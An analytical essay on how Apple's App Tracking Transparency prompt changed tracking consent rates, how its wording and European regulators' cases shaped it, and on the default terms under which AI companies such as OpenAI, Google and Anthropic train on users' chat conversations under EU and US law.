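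Apple's new default therefore caused very little of the fall by itself, but ending the old one caused a great deal of it. Of the 735 impressions that used to be trackable, 532 came from people whose inaction had counted as consent under the opt-out, and who refused once they were asked or went into the settings.

The oddest result in the table is that the share of adults blocking tracking across the whole device rose from 21% to 46%. People had to find that switch in the phone's settings under both rules, so if they had just been keeping the default, the share should hardly have changed. Publicity may have contributed, and so may the repeated prompts, which kept telling people about tracking and gave them a reason to stop the prompts altogether.

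Kraft and colleagues also found that where more people had blocked requests for the whole device, a larger share of those still being asked said yes. The correlation between leaving requests on and agreeing to them was −0.33 across countries and days, and −0.44 across countries and apps. We would expect this if reluctant people turn requests off altogether, as Lundell predicted. The people who answer the prompt are therefore a poor sample of everyone, and the 36% acceptance rate among those asked on the last day is probably higher than it would be if all adults were asked.

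In an online experiment on organ donation, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 42% of respondents agreed to be donors under an opt-in and 82% under an opt-out. When respondents had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed, so most were apparently willing and the opt-in default had understated this. On the iPhone, by contrast, 64% of Americans refused tracking when they had to choose, so the earlier opt-out default had overstated people's willingness, at least as measured by Apple's wording of the question.

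That narrows the bounds a good deal. Most of the people in the middle were willing to tap a button or change a setting to stop tracking, so it would be strange to say they had no preference. But refusing doesn't prove that someone had thought the choice through. Hutton and Ellis's *Exploring User Motivations Behind iOS App Tracking Transparency Decisions*, a study of 312 people, found that 51% said they had rejected tracking for privacy reasons, yet people who scored higher on a measure of privacy concern were no less likely to accept it.

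## How much did the wording and layout of the prompt matter?

The prompt's wording and layout made some difference, though probably much less than the decision to ask everyone. In the largest experiment on this, people were about half as likely to agree on the ATT prompt as on the screen Apple uses for its own advertising. If that gap carried over to real phones, it would account for roughly a sixth of the fall in tracking. The short explanations developers write inside the prompt seem to have little effect on whether people agree, and more on what they think they are agreeing to.

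### The ATT prompt against Apple's own

Apple designed both the ATT prompt and the Personalized Ads prompt, which covers ads in the App Store, News and Stocks. The ATT prompt has the refusal button above "Allow", while the Personalized Ads prompt has the button for agreeing on top. The Personalized Ads prompt also has a longer text, which describes the benefits and includes Apple's claim that it "does not track you".

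*ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared the ATT prompt with Apple's own. YouGov, a survey firm, recruited 7,000 adults in the United States and 4,000 in Britain who said they used an iPhone. About half, chosen at random, saw a mock-up of the ATT prompt, and the rest saw a mock-up of Apple's. The researchers also randomly varied which company was asking, choosing from Apple and brands the person had heard of, such as Facebook, Nike and Walmart. Some people therefore saw Nike asking with Apple's prompt, and others saw Apple asking with the ATT prompt. Everyone then said which button they would choose.

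Only 13% would have agreed on the ATT prompt, compared with 25% on Apple's, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. The choice of screen affected agreement more than the company named on it. The regression results imply that about 27% would agree to a request from Apple on Apple's own screen, and 14% on the ATT prompt. For Facebook, the figures are about 22% and 10%.

The gap in agreement between Apple's screen and the ATT prompt was widest among people who had said beforehand that they liked personalised ads. Baviskar and colleagues put it at 15.1 points for this group, but that number seems to average effects over the whole sample. The coefficients for this group imply a gap of 30 points, since about 62% would agree on Apple's screen and 32% on the ATT prompt.

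Their conclusion that the ATT prompt can lead people to act against their own preferences doesn't quite follow, because the two screens are about different things. The ATT prompt is about tracking people across other companies' apps, while Apple's is about showing them relevant ads. Someone can like relevant ads and still not want to be tracked to get them. A difference in people's choices is a framing effect only if the options are the same, and Apple and the regulators disagree about whether they are here.

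About 75% of those who saw the ATT prompt thought that agreeing would give the app their location, compared with 66% of those who saw Apple's prompt. An iPhone app needs separate permission for location, so most people were wrong whichever prompt they saw, and the ATT prompt made the mistake more common.

Chowdhury and Deisenroth, two of the five authors, work at Meta and hold a financial interest in it. A third, Sokol, has consulted for Meta and had already co-written a paper arguing that Apple's policy harms competition "under the guise of protecting privacy". Meta did not fund the study, but few companies lost more from ATT. Random assignment makes the comparison itself hard to bias, but it doesn't protect the choice of what to compare. The two screens differed in verb, button order, length and tone, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference in responses. People also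 only said what they would do, and 13% is well below the rates developers were seeing on real phones.

### What the British regulator saw on the screen

CMA's *Appendix J* (2022), part of the final report of its study of mobile platforms, examines the same two screens element by element, starting with the fixed question. Developers told the CMA that people take "track" to mean surveillance, including of their location and voice. Apple replied that people understand the word, partly because its Safari browser has had a feature with "Tracking Prevention" in the name since 2017. But an internal Apple document suggested that the company thought the word might have a negative connotation.

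The CMA also objected to the order of the buttons. The option to refuse comes first, and research on choices between two options suggests that people lean towards the one they reach first. One developer said that Apple had put "Allow" on top until about February 2021. Apple said that the prompt follows the standard form of its system alerts, which place buttons side by side only when the labels are short, and "Ask App Not to Track" is too long for that. The CMA was also concerned that Apple sets its own question in bold and the developer's explanation in plain type, so a hurried reader sees only Apple's question.

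Apple had considered versions with different wording and a different button order. It told the CMA that it had gathered feedback from developers but had not tested the ATT prompt or its own prompt on users. This seems to me the most damaging fact in the appendix, because Apple could have settled several of these arguments with two weeks of user testing.

The same appendix contains the best evidence against a large effect. Apple reported that between 10% and 20% of users in Britain opted in through its own prompt in January 2022, while several developers reported opt-in rates of 20% to 30% for the ATT prompt. If Apple's design were much more persuasive, we would expect its rate to be the higher one. The CMA conceded that the difference was smaller than it had expected.

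Apple's rate is a poor measure, though. It is the share of App Store searches from phones with personalised ads switched on, so people who search a lot count for more. iOS also didn't show the prompt to existing users who had already switched personalised ads off, and they seem to count as refusals. But if they were a fifth of users, leaving them out would only raise a 15% rate to about 19%. The survey is still better evidence that the screen matters, because it held everything else equal. Apple's figures are a reason to treat the survey's estimate of the effect's size as high.

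### How much of the fall the wording could explain

On the last day covered by Kraft and colleagues' American data, 36% of the users whom an app had asked agreed to be tracked. By a rough calculation, this made 168 of every 1,000 ad impressions trackable.

In the YouGov survey, the odds of agreeing were 2.3 times as high on Apple's screen as on the ATT prompt. Multiplying the real odds of agreeing by 2.3 raises the share who agree from 36% to 56%, and the trackable impressions from 168 to about 264. The tracking rate would then have been 26% instead of 17%, compared with 74% before ATT. Friendlier wording and layout would have kept about 96 of the 567 trackable impressions that disappeared, or 17%.

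This calculation covers only the direct effect on people who answered the prompt. If repeatedly seeing the word "track" led people to block all requests in Settings, the wording hurt advertisers more than the calculation shows. On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the effect, because it assumes people would act as they said they would in a hypothetical survey and ignores Apple's disappointing results with its own screen. I would guess that the true share is closer to a tenth than a third, but nobody has measured it.

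### What developers could change

Developers write the purpose string and can show a screen of their own before the prompt. DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021), in *Ask App Not to Track*, looked at how the 200 most popular free apps used these options on 1 June 2021. Ninety-one asked for permission. About half of these stressed the benefits of agreeing, 2% stressed the downsides of refusing, and 8% hinted that they might start charging. Just under a quarter showed their own screen first.

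They then tested these tactics on 950 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants installed a working news app on their own iPhones, and the app showed them a pop-up identical to Apple's. Only the developer's part varied, in nine versions. The app recorded which button each person tapped, so the results are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers.

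Only the stated purpose clearly mattered. When the app promised more relevant articles, 50.0% allowed tracking, compared with 35.7% when it said it would share data with partners to show ads elsewhere. Praising the benefits and warning of the downsides gave almost identical rates, 42.3% and 42.2%. A threat to start charging and an introductory page each lowered acceptance slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant.

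DeGiulio and colleagues infer that Apple's standard format protects people from manipulation. I think this is plausible but a bit strong. Each version had only about 105 participants, and two groups of that size can differ by 13 points by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. The result for purpose is borderline, at p = 0.04, and is one of several comparisons. All nine versions used the same fixed question and buttons, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the word "track".

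Developers' own tests, as they described them to the CMA, gave less consistent results. One developer found that its introductory screen did worst when it contained the word "tracking" and best when it referred to "ads personalisation", which is close to the language of Apple's own prompt. It also found that most people decide as soon as they have read the heading. King, which makes *Candy Crush*, got more acceptances with a screen that looked like part of the game, and Spotify got more with shorter text. Audiomack, a music app, reached 64% acceptance with a screen explaining that agreeing would help keep the service free. Other developers dropped their extra screen after finding that it annoyed people and lowered the acceptance rate. The successes are ones that companies chose to report, so they show what is possible more than what is typical.

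Apple limited what developers could write. The publisher of the *Daily Mail* proposed "keep the app free" and "get better ads" as purpose strings. Apple rejected both as misleading and suggested "help keep the app free" and "get more relevant ads" instead. King had to remove a line about continuing to earn rewards.

Apple doesn't seem to apply these standards consistently. *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024) compared the purpose strings of 4,000 apps with Apple's guidelines. Only 41% explained the request clearly and without inducements. The paper describes the other 59% as "dark patterns", meaning designs that trick people, which is too harsh for some of them. About 25% of the apps were merely obscure, telling people for instance that the app wanted their "IDFA", and another 6% gave no real purpose. The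 remaining 29% hinted at rewards or promised things that tracking doesn't deliver, such as fewer ads or better content.

Developers' own screens were worse. Of the 273 that Mohamed and colleagues found, 23% gave a clear and honest explanation. Among apps with both a proper purpose string and their own screen, nearly three quarters put something misleading or enticing on that screen.

Mohamed and colleagues showed 114 iPhone users a prototype of an app with one of five kinds of text, and asked how likely they would be to allow tracking, on a scale where 5 meant a firm refusal. The five groups' averages ranged from 4.4 to 4.7. With about 23 people in each group and nearly everyone already inclined to refuse, the study could hardly have detected a difference between the texts.

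The study did detect differences in belief. People who read a hint about rewards rated their chance of getting one at 2.1 out of 5 if they agreed and 1.2 if they refused. Promises of better features had a similar effect on what people expected from the app. These ratings are still low, so the text made people slightly more hopeful without fooling them outright. In every group, people also thought that refusing would stop the app from using their email address or location to track them, although iOS blocks only the IDFA. More than a quarter found something in the text vague. A misleading purpose string can therefore make consent less informed without changing the opt-in rate.

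### The European cases

Competition authorities brought the European cases. They focused on Apple's position as both rule-maker and seller of advertising, and the number of people who agreed to tracking was secondary. The authorities found fault with different parts of the arrangement.

France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million on 31 March 2025 for the way it ran ATT between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to the second consent window that apps had to add, which made people agree twice but refuse only once. Apple asked only once for consent to its own personalised ads, and before iOS 15 it didn't ask at all. France's privacy regulator had suggested small changes that would have let a single window replace the two.

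Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. It also focused on the double request, and found that Apple had imposed terms on developers that went further than privacy required.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt looked most closely at what users see. In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, it objected that Apple's definition of tracking leaves out Apple's own combining of data from the App Store, Apple accounts and devices. It counted up to four consecutive dialogs for users of other companies' apps and at most two for users of Apple's. It also considered that Apple's dialogs encouraged people to agree, while the ATT prompt steered them towards refusing. The authority looked at Apple's financial interest as well. Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe* explains that Apple generally takes no share of a publisher's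 advertising revenue but earns commission on some purchases and subscriptions, so it can gain when an app switches from ads to charging users.

Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe. It later offered changes, and the Bundeskartellamt consulted the industry on them, according to MacRumors' *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025). The case ended on 17 August 2026 with commitments instead of a fine. Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from the prompt, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany* (2026).

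Apple's defence is that it "holds itself to a higher standard" than it requires of other developers. *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*, by Tsai, quotes a scornful critic who repeats that line. The defence has some merit, since Apple asks before using its own data and doesn't require other developers to do the same. Apple has also told the CMA that its prompt looks different because Apple does not track.

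The CMA rejected this reasoning. The data Apple treats as its own includes people's downloads and purchases in all other companies' apps, sorted by category. Someone who buys a subscription in a dating app probably doesn't see that as a matter between themselves and Apple. On this view, Apple is tracking people in the ordinary sense, and its friendlier screen is a privilege. I find the CMA's argument stronger on the definition of tracking. But it doesn't follow that the ATT prompt is the misleading one of the two, since Apple's screen could instead be made as blunt as everyone else's.

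### The prompt in iOS 27.2

Apple announced the redesign on 16 September 2026 as the result of agreements with some European competition authorities, and shipped it in iOS 27.2 on 26 October. Rijo describes the sample screen that Apple published.

| | Original prompt | Alternative EU prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | To "track" activity across other companies' apps and websites | To "link" activity in the app with other companies' data |
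| Purpose in Apple's text | None | Personalised advertising or measuring advertising |
| Data brokers | Not mentioned | The app may share information with them |
| Refusal button | "Ask App Not to Track" | "Reject" |
| Developer's explanation | Purpose string in plain type | Its own heading, with bold, italics and lists, and an optional page of further information |
| Asking again | Only after the person reinstalls the app | One year after the last answer |

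Apple has also renamed the device-wide switch in the EU, and it now refers to requests "to link your activity across companies". The switch still blocks all requests, including the yearly ones. The new version is compulsory in five EU countries and optional in the rest. The German commitments changed the ATT prompt substantially but brought only minor clarifications to Apple's own Personalized Ads prompt.

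The changes don't all favor acceptance. Dropping "track" should raise it, judging by the developers' tests, and so should the extra room for explanation. But "Reject" is plainer than asking an app not to do something, and the sentence about data brokers tells people something the original prompt left out, which few will find reassuring.

The yearly request can only help developers, because an app may ask again whatever the first answer was, but a developer who already has a yes has no reason to. Suppose 35 of 100 people agree at first. The *Daily Mail*'s publisher told the CMA that 5.7% of people who had refused changed their minds when it asked them to reconsider. If each yearly request persuades the same share of those still refusing, 39 people will have agreed after one year and about 45 after three, through repeated asking alone. The publisher had to send people to Settings, so a fresh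 prompt with an "Allow" button might well do better. Withdrawals would offset some of this increase, but people rarely go looking for a setting.

The redesign is too recent for its acceptance rate to mean much. The measurement firms' regular series end well before it, and the first numbers will come from people who update quickly, which also distorted the figures in spring 2021. But it is a good opportunity to measure the effect of wording. Apps in Germany have to use the new prompt, and apps in Switzerland keep the old one, while Austrian developers can pick whichever suits them. A firm with data on the same apps in all three countries could separate the effect of the new wording from that of everything else that changed that autumn. Switzerland is a better comparison for Germany than Austria is, because developers there don't choose the prompt.

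### Is any wording neutral?

The CMA and Britain's data protection regulator agreed that changes to the prompt should be "outcome neutral", with the aim of helping people understand and decide rather than raising the number who agree. By that standard, the new prompt would be a success if people understood it better, even if more of them refused.

This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't determine the wording. "Track" and "link" are both accurate, but "track" suggests surveillance and "link" suggests routine data processing. During the CMA's inquiry, someone recommended replacing "track" with "use" and adding "to optimize your experience". According to the CMA, Apple objected that nobody would understand "optimize" to mean linking their data for personalised advertising. Apple was surely right about that, and the same objection applies to some extent to "Personalized Ads", which describes what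 people receive but not what they give up. The aim doesn't determine the layout either, since one button has to come first.

Some of the bias can still be removed. A designer can randomize the order of the buttons, so that its effect cancels out over many users, and can require every company to use the same screen, including the company that wrote the rules. Bias from wording is harder to remove. The best available test is to ask people afterwards what they think they agreed to, and choose the version that the fewest people misunderstood. Both screens in the YouGov survey did badly on this test, because most people thought they were giving away their location.

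Even with a screen that passed, some people's answers would depend on the phrasing. If everyone who agreed on the ATT prompt would also have agreed on Apple's, the survey implies that 13% would say yes to either screen, 75% would say no to either, and 12% would say yes only to Apple's. That 12% is much smaller than the 61% of American adults whose status changed when Apple switched the rule from opt-out to opt-in, but a company that writes its own request will still be tempted to count the whole 12% as willing.

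## On what terms do AI companies train on conversations today?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns a setting off. Meta and Amazon appeared to do the same in 2025. Microsoft did too until August 2026, when it released a version of its Copilot chatbot whose conversations it doesn't use to train its main models. Business customers are usually exempt unless they opt in.

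Chat training works much as iPhone tracking did before April 2021: the default suits the company, and people have to find the switch to change it. The switches are better than Limit Ad Tracking was in some ways, and Anthropic asked its users about training on screen. But turning a switch off often stops less than users would expect from its label. Neither EU nor US law clearly requires an opt-in for ordinary chats, although EU law sets conditions that some companies may fail to meet.

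### The terms at six companies

The table gives the terms for each company's consumer chatbot. The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as it stood in November 2026. The Gemini terms come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated March 2026, and the answers to privacy questions on the same page, dated May. Anthropic announced its terms for Claude in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found them still in force in February 2026. Microsoft has separate support pages for its updated Copilot app and the older one. The rows for Meta and Amazon follow King, Klyman and colleagues' May 2025 reading of those companies' policies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), and the terms may have changed since. Some entries on human review and minors also come from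 Christakis and from King, Klyman and colleagues.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | How to refuse | Retention | Human review | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use temporary chats | No fixed limit for saved chats; up to 30 days for temporary ones | Yes, by staff and contractors | Accounts from age 13; a parent can control training on a linked teen account |
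| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Yes, after separating the chat from the account | Teenagers' chats only if they opt in (May 2025) |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Turn off "Help improve Claude", or use incognito chats | Five years with training on; 30 days with it off; up to two years for chats that safety filters flag | Yes, after separating the chat from the user's ID | No accounts under 18 |
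| Microsoft (Copilot) | Updated app: no. Older app: yes | Older app: turn off "Training on conversation activity" | Older app: 18 months | Yes; the older app has no way to refuse it | Older app: no training on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta (Meta AI), May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit | Yes, by contractors, according to press reports | Accounts from age 13, with no separate training terms |
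| Amazon (Nova), May 2025 | Probably | None stated | No fixed limit | Possible, according to a notice in the chat window | Unclear |

Microsoft began moving people to the updated Copilot app on 18 August 2026, but the change doesn't cover everyone yet. According to Microsoft, web users move automatically, but mobile users have to download the new version. The older app's terms still apply to anyone who hasn't moved. Under those terms, training is on by default, except for people who are signed out, under 18 or in one of six countries, including Brazil and South Korea.

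The new promise is also narrower than it sounds. Microsoft says it doesn't use prompts, responses or files to train "foundation models", the large general models that chatbots run on, which leaves room for other kinds of product improvement. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Users' Prompts and Uploaded Images Are Reviewed by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises a September report by the news site 404 Media, based on internal documents. 404 Media found that at least hundreds of contractors sometimes see a user's prompt, the uploaded photo and two Copilot edits of it, and pick the better edit. One contractor said that faces are "always uncensored". Microsoft answered that it uses customer data as its terms describe, including to improve its products. The report doesn't contradict the new terms, since rating image edits need not involve training a foundation model, but someone who had read those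 terms would probably not expect a stranger to look at their photo.

The default is reversed for business accounts. OpenAI doesn't train by default on conversations from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its API, the interface for building ChatGPT's models into other products. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that organisations are excluded "unless they explicitly opt-in". Anthropic's 2025 change also left out Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and its API. Microsoft excludes work and school accounts.

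The default depends on the kind of contract. People who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Max have the same default as people who pay nothing, so King and colleagues are slightly off when they call this a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default and the public doesn't. A law firm or a hospital has its own duties of confidentiality and will go elsewhere if a supplier can't meet them, while an individual subscriber has to take the standard terms. These companies already run an opt-in for a large part of their customers, so running one is clearly feasible, but that doesn't show whether they could do without the consumer data as well.

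### What researchers found in the policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to product pages and FAQs. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from its screens. They sorted the resulting 28 documents by topic by hand, to avoid the risk of errors from language models, and a second person checked each one. Their categories came mainly from California's privacy law. They picked the six companies because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and together account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market by some estimates.

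The study's main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. It also found that the terms are scattered. A person who wanted to know how OpenAI used chats in May 2025 had to read six documents. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy omitted something that a secondary page disclosed. Microsoft and Meta also reserved the right to train on data from their other products, such as Bing searches or Facebook photos. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

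The evidence for "all six" is uneven. For Amazon, the only evidence is a notice in the Nova chat window that the company may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Amazon's privacy policies don't mention AI training, and the paper's comparison table marks the company's default as "not specified". The paper is also inconsistent about whether Amazon accepts teenagers. According to the text, it accepts users from the age of 13, but according to the table it refuses them.

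A broader limit is that policies show only what a company allows itself to do. In many of them, the company says only that it "may" use chats for training. King and colleagues assume that it does unless it says otherwise. That is a fair way to judge users' exposure, but it doesn't show whether a company trains on most conversations or a tiny sample, or how it picks them.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. He left out Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products. Between 1 and 23 February 2026 he collected policies, help pages and screenshots, and recorded the default, how users can refuse and what they lose by refusing. Recording what users lose is the most useful addition to the earlier study, because a choice is less free when refusing means losing something.

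He concluded that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. That is slightly too strong even for the providers he studied, since he found that DeepSeek doesn't explain its default clearly, and Microsoft has since moved away from training by default. Like King and colleagues, he didn't audit what the companies do internally.

### What refusing leaves out

Someone who turns training off may turn it back on for a conversation without noticing. Suppose a woman who has switched off "Improve the model for everyone" asks ChatGPT about her father's illness, then asks for a soup recipe and gives the answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including the part about her father. Its help pages disclose this, but the version of the same explanation on its main website, dated 13 March 2026, omits the sentence about feedback.

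Christakis found the same rule at xAI, stated on a help page but not beside the switch. He counted "at least two" companies that let feedback override a refusal. Google also does this under its terms, and its rule covers more data. When a person with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any files in them and any data from connected apps such as Google Workspace. People review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that Anthropic may still process content that users report through feedback after they have opted out.

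Treating feedback as permission to train on the whole conversation has some justification. A rating is of little use to a developer without the conversation it rates, and someone who taps the button is at least trying to tell the company something. But a thumbs-up on a recipe is not agreement to share a medical history, so it would fail any of the tests of consent for not being specific enough.

Safety is another exception. Anthropic may use conversations that its automated filters flag as harmful to improve its safety models, whatever the user has chosen. OpenAI may do something similar during sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved people access to its models for sensitive cybersecurity work. Even when Keep Activity is off, human reviewers at Google may read chats to protect the company, its users and the public.

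Some exceptions arise because the settings are split up. ChatGPT has a separate control for voice recordings. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has another for the wider contents of the user's project, and the main switch doesn't affect it. Google says its activity settings don't control the use of chats "to create anonymized data" for improving its services.

Refusing also works only forwards. OpenAI applies a refusal to new conversations, and Anthropic's covers new chats but may not stop training that is already under way. No company takes a conversation back out of a model that has learned from it. (For the older Copilot app, the Microsoft FAQ promises to exclude "past, present, and future conversations" from training, while Microsoft's page on privacy controls mentions only future ones.)

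Companies also differ in what people lose by refusing. OpenAI lets people refuse and keep their chat history, which Christakis treats as the benchmark. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both saved history and training, so a person who wants to return to last week's conversation has to let Google train on it. Some connected apps also stop working with the setting off. Apple's ATT rules forbid apps from withholding features from people who refuse tracking.

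On the iPhone, the operating system enforces a user's refusal to be tracked, but in chat training the company that wants the data also holds it and controls the setting. Users have to trust that their refusal works, and outsiders can't easily check.

### How Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out

Anthropic is the only large developer known to have had an opt-in for chat training and dropped it. Until September 2025, its privacy policy allowed training on a person's conversations with Claude only if they had "explicitly opted in". Christakis writes that Anthropic previously did not train on consumer chats, except those on which users had submitted feedback. The two accounts are consistent if feedback was the main way people opted in.

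One footnote in King and colleagues wrongly describes the change as a move "from opt-out for model training to opt-in". Their main text gives the correct direction, from opt-in to opt-out, as does Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms.

Anthropic announced the new terms on 28 August 2025 for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code. New users would choose during sign-up whether to allow training, and existing users would see a pop-up. The pop-up contained a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude", according to Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training*. The toggle was already on, so anyone who accepted the terms without changing it agreed to training. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients,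 explained that people who didn't want Anthropic to use their data had to "actively opt out".

*Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025), published on the day of the announcement, reported a deadline of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's page now gives 8 October, so the company evidently extended the deadline. After that date, existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

People who never responded to Anthropic's pop-up stopped being users, so Anthropic got no new data from them. People who clicked through it to get back to work joined the training programme, because that answer was preselected. The pop-up therefore didn't require an active choice, as the ATT prompt does. It was still much more open than an unadvertised setting several menus deep, since everyone who stayed had at least seen a screen with the toggle on it.

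The change applied to new or resumed chats. According to Christakis, reopening an old conversation after accepting the terms brought it under the current setting. A chat that began under the old opt-in rule could therefore become training material if the user resumed it.

The same toggle set how long Anthropic keeps the data. The retention period rose from 30 days to five years for people who left training on, and stayed at 30 days for people who turned it off. A conversation the user deletes isn't used in future training, and the five-year period no longer applies to it. Christakis objects that linking training to retention makes it hard to say what a person has agreed to, because someone might accept one and not the other.

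Anthropic said it wanted the data mainly to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and to help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention would "better support model development and safety improvements". Wheeler reports that Anthropic also cited a "legitimate interest" in making sure that advanced AI has a positive impact on society. When Loizos asked what had prompted the change, the company referred her to its blog post.

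These reasons are credible, but they would have applied equally in 2024, when the opt-in was still in place. King and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. Developers say they have already collected most of the English text they can get from the web, and they now pay publishers for more. Conversations with a company's own users are one of the few large sources left. Anthropic hasn't given this as its motive, though it would explain the timing better than the published reasons.

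The language used to describe the change makes it harder to follow. Anthropic described it as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", which would describe an opt-in equally well. Christakis writes of users who "opt in" when he means those who leave the toggle on, and King and colleagues write of "opt-ins by default". A company could later report a high opt-in rate from a toggle that is on by default, but that rate wouldn't be comparable with any of the ATT rates.

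### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The two realistic bases for training on chats are consent and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests requires no agreement, but the company must have a lawful interest of its own, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Those people may object afterwards.

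AI companies have mostly chosen legitimate interests as their legal basis for training on conversations. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on it. Google gives the most detailed account. It relies on its contract with users to answer their questions, on legitimate interests to improve its models with their chats, and on consent to improve its services with recordings of their voice or of Gemini Live sessions. The same product has an opt-out for text and an opt-in for audio. This division doesn't match how sensitive the data is, because a written account of a marriage breaking down can be far more revealing than a recording of somebody asking about the weather.

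The legal effect of a pre-set toggle also depends on which legal basis the company chooses. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment that a box ticked in advance isn't valid consent. So leaving Anthropic's toggle on can't amount to consent in the EU, however clearly the pop-up described it. But the toggle can give users a way to object, which companies relying on legitimate interests must provide.

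The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed AI training in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board accepted that legitimate interests can be a valid basis for developing AI models, and gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of an acceptable interest. But each case must be assessed individually. The company must consider whether it could reach its goal with less personal data, or none, and then weigh its interest against the effect on people, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect the use.

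On that last point, the board considers that publishing the information in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to show that people expect their data to go into a model. It lists measures that can tip the balance in the company's favour, such as removing identifying details, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and offering an opt-out that needs no justification. A clearly labelled switch that works from the first conversation fits this list well, but less so if a feedback button can override it or if using it takes away the user's chat history.

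The opinion also warns that if a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, using the model may be unlawful too.

The opinion didn't address two questions that matter a lot for conversations, which are whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the chat, namely to answer it, and how the rules on sensitive data apply. The GDPR prohibits the use of information about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but legitimate interests isn't. This seems the most serious legal weakness in the present arrangement, because people tell chatbots about these subjects. A company that trains on ordinary conversations is bound to take in some sensitive ones, and asking users to leave such details out doesn't solve the problem. Christakis points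 out that a task force of the same board had already said in May 2024 that companies can't shift responsibility onto users by telling them they are answerable for what they type.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test and except where another law expressly requires consent. People would have an unconditional right to object. Another amendment would create a limited exception to the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data, for data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from disclosing it.

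For chat training this would turn a contested reading of the law into a fairly secure one, and it would make an EU opt-in requirement less likely. An unconditional right to object would be stronger than the present one, which lets a company refuse in some circumstances. The proposal has no force unless the European Parliament and the EU's member states in the Council both adopt it, and they can rewrite it first. Until then companies have to justify chat training under the existing text. (A separate proposal from the same day concerns the AI Act and doesn't change the legal basis for training on chats.)

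### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law. King and colleagues count 20 states that have passed one, and California's Consumer Privacy Act is the broadest of these laws. It gives residents rights over their personal data, such as the right to delete it, correct it and tell a company not to sell or share it, but it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting it.

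None of these is a right to refuse training. The right to stop sales and sharing comes closest, but "sharing" in this law means passing data to another company for advertising based on people's activity across different businesses. Apple defines tracking in nearly the same way, and a company that trains its own model on its own chatbot's conversations falls outside both definitions. Californians can also limit the use of their sensitive information, but only when a company uses it to infer things about them, and a developer could argue that training doesn't do that.

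A more promising argument relies on the rules about purpose. California's regulations require a company to get consent unless its use of personal data is reasonably necessary and in line with what the consumer would expect. Whether people expect a chatbot to learn from what they type is a factual question, and the answer may change as training on conversations becomes better known.

Other state rules concern disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expect this requirement to have little effect. Connecticut goes a little further with an amendment, in force since July 2026, that requires companies to say in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

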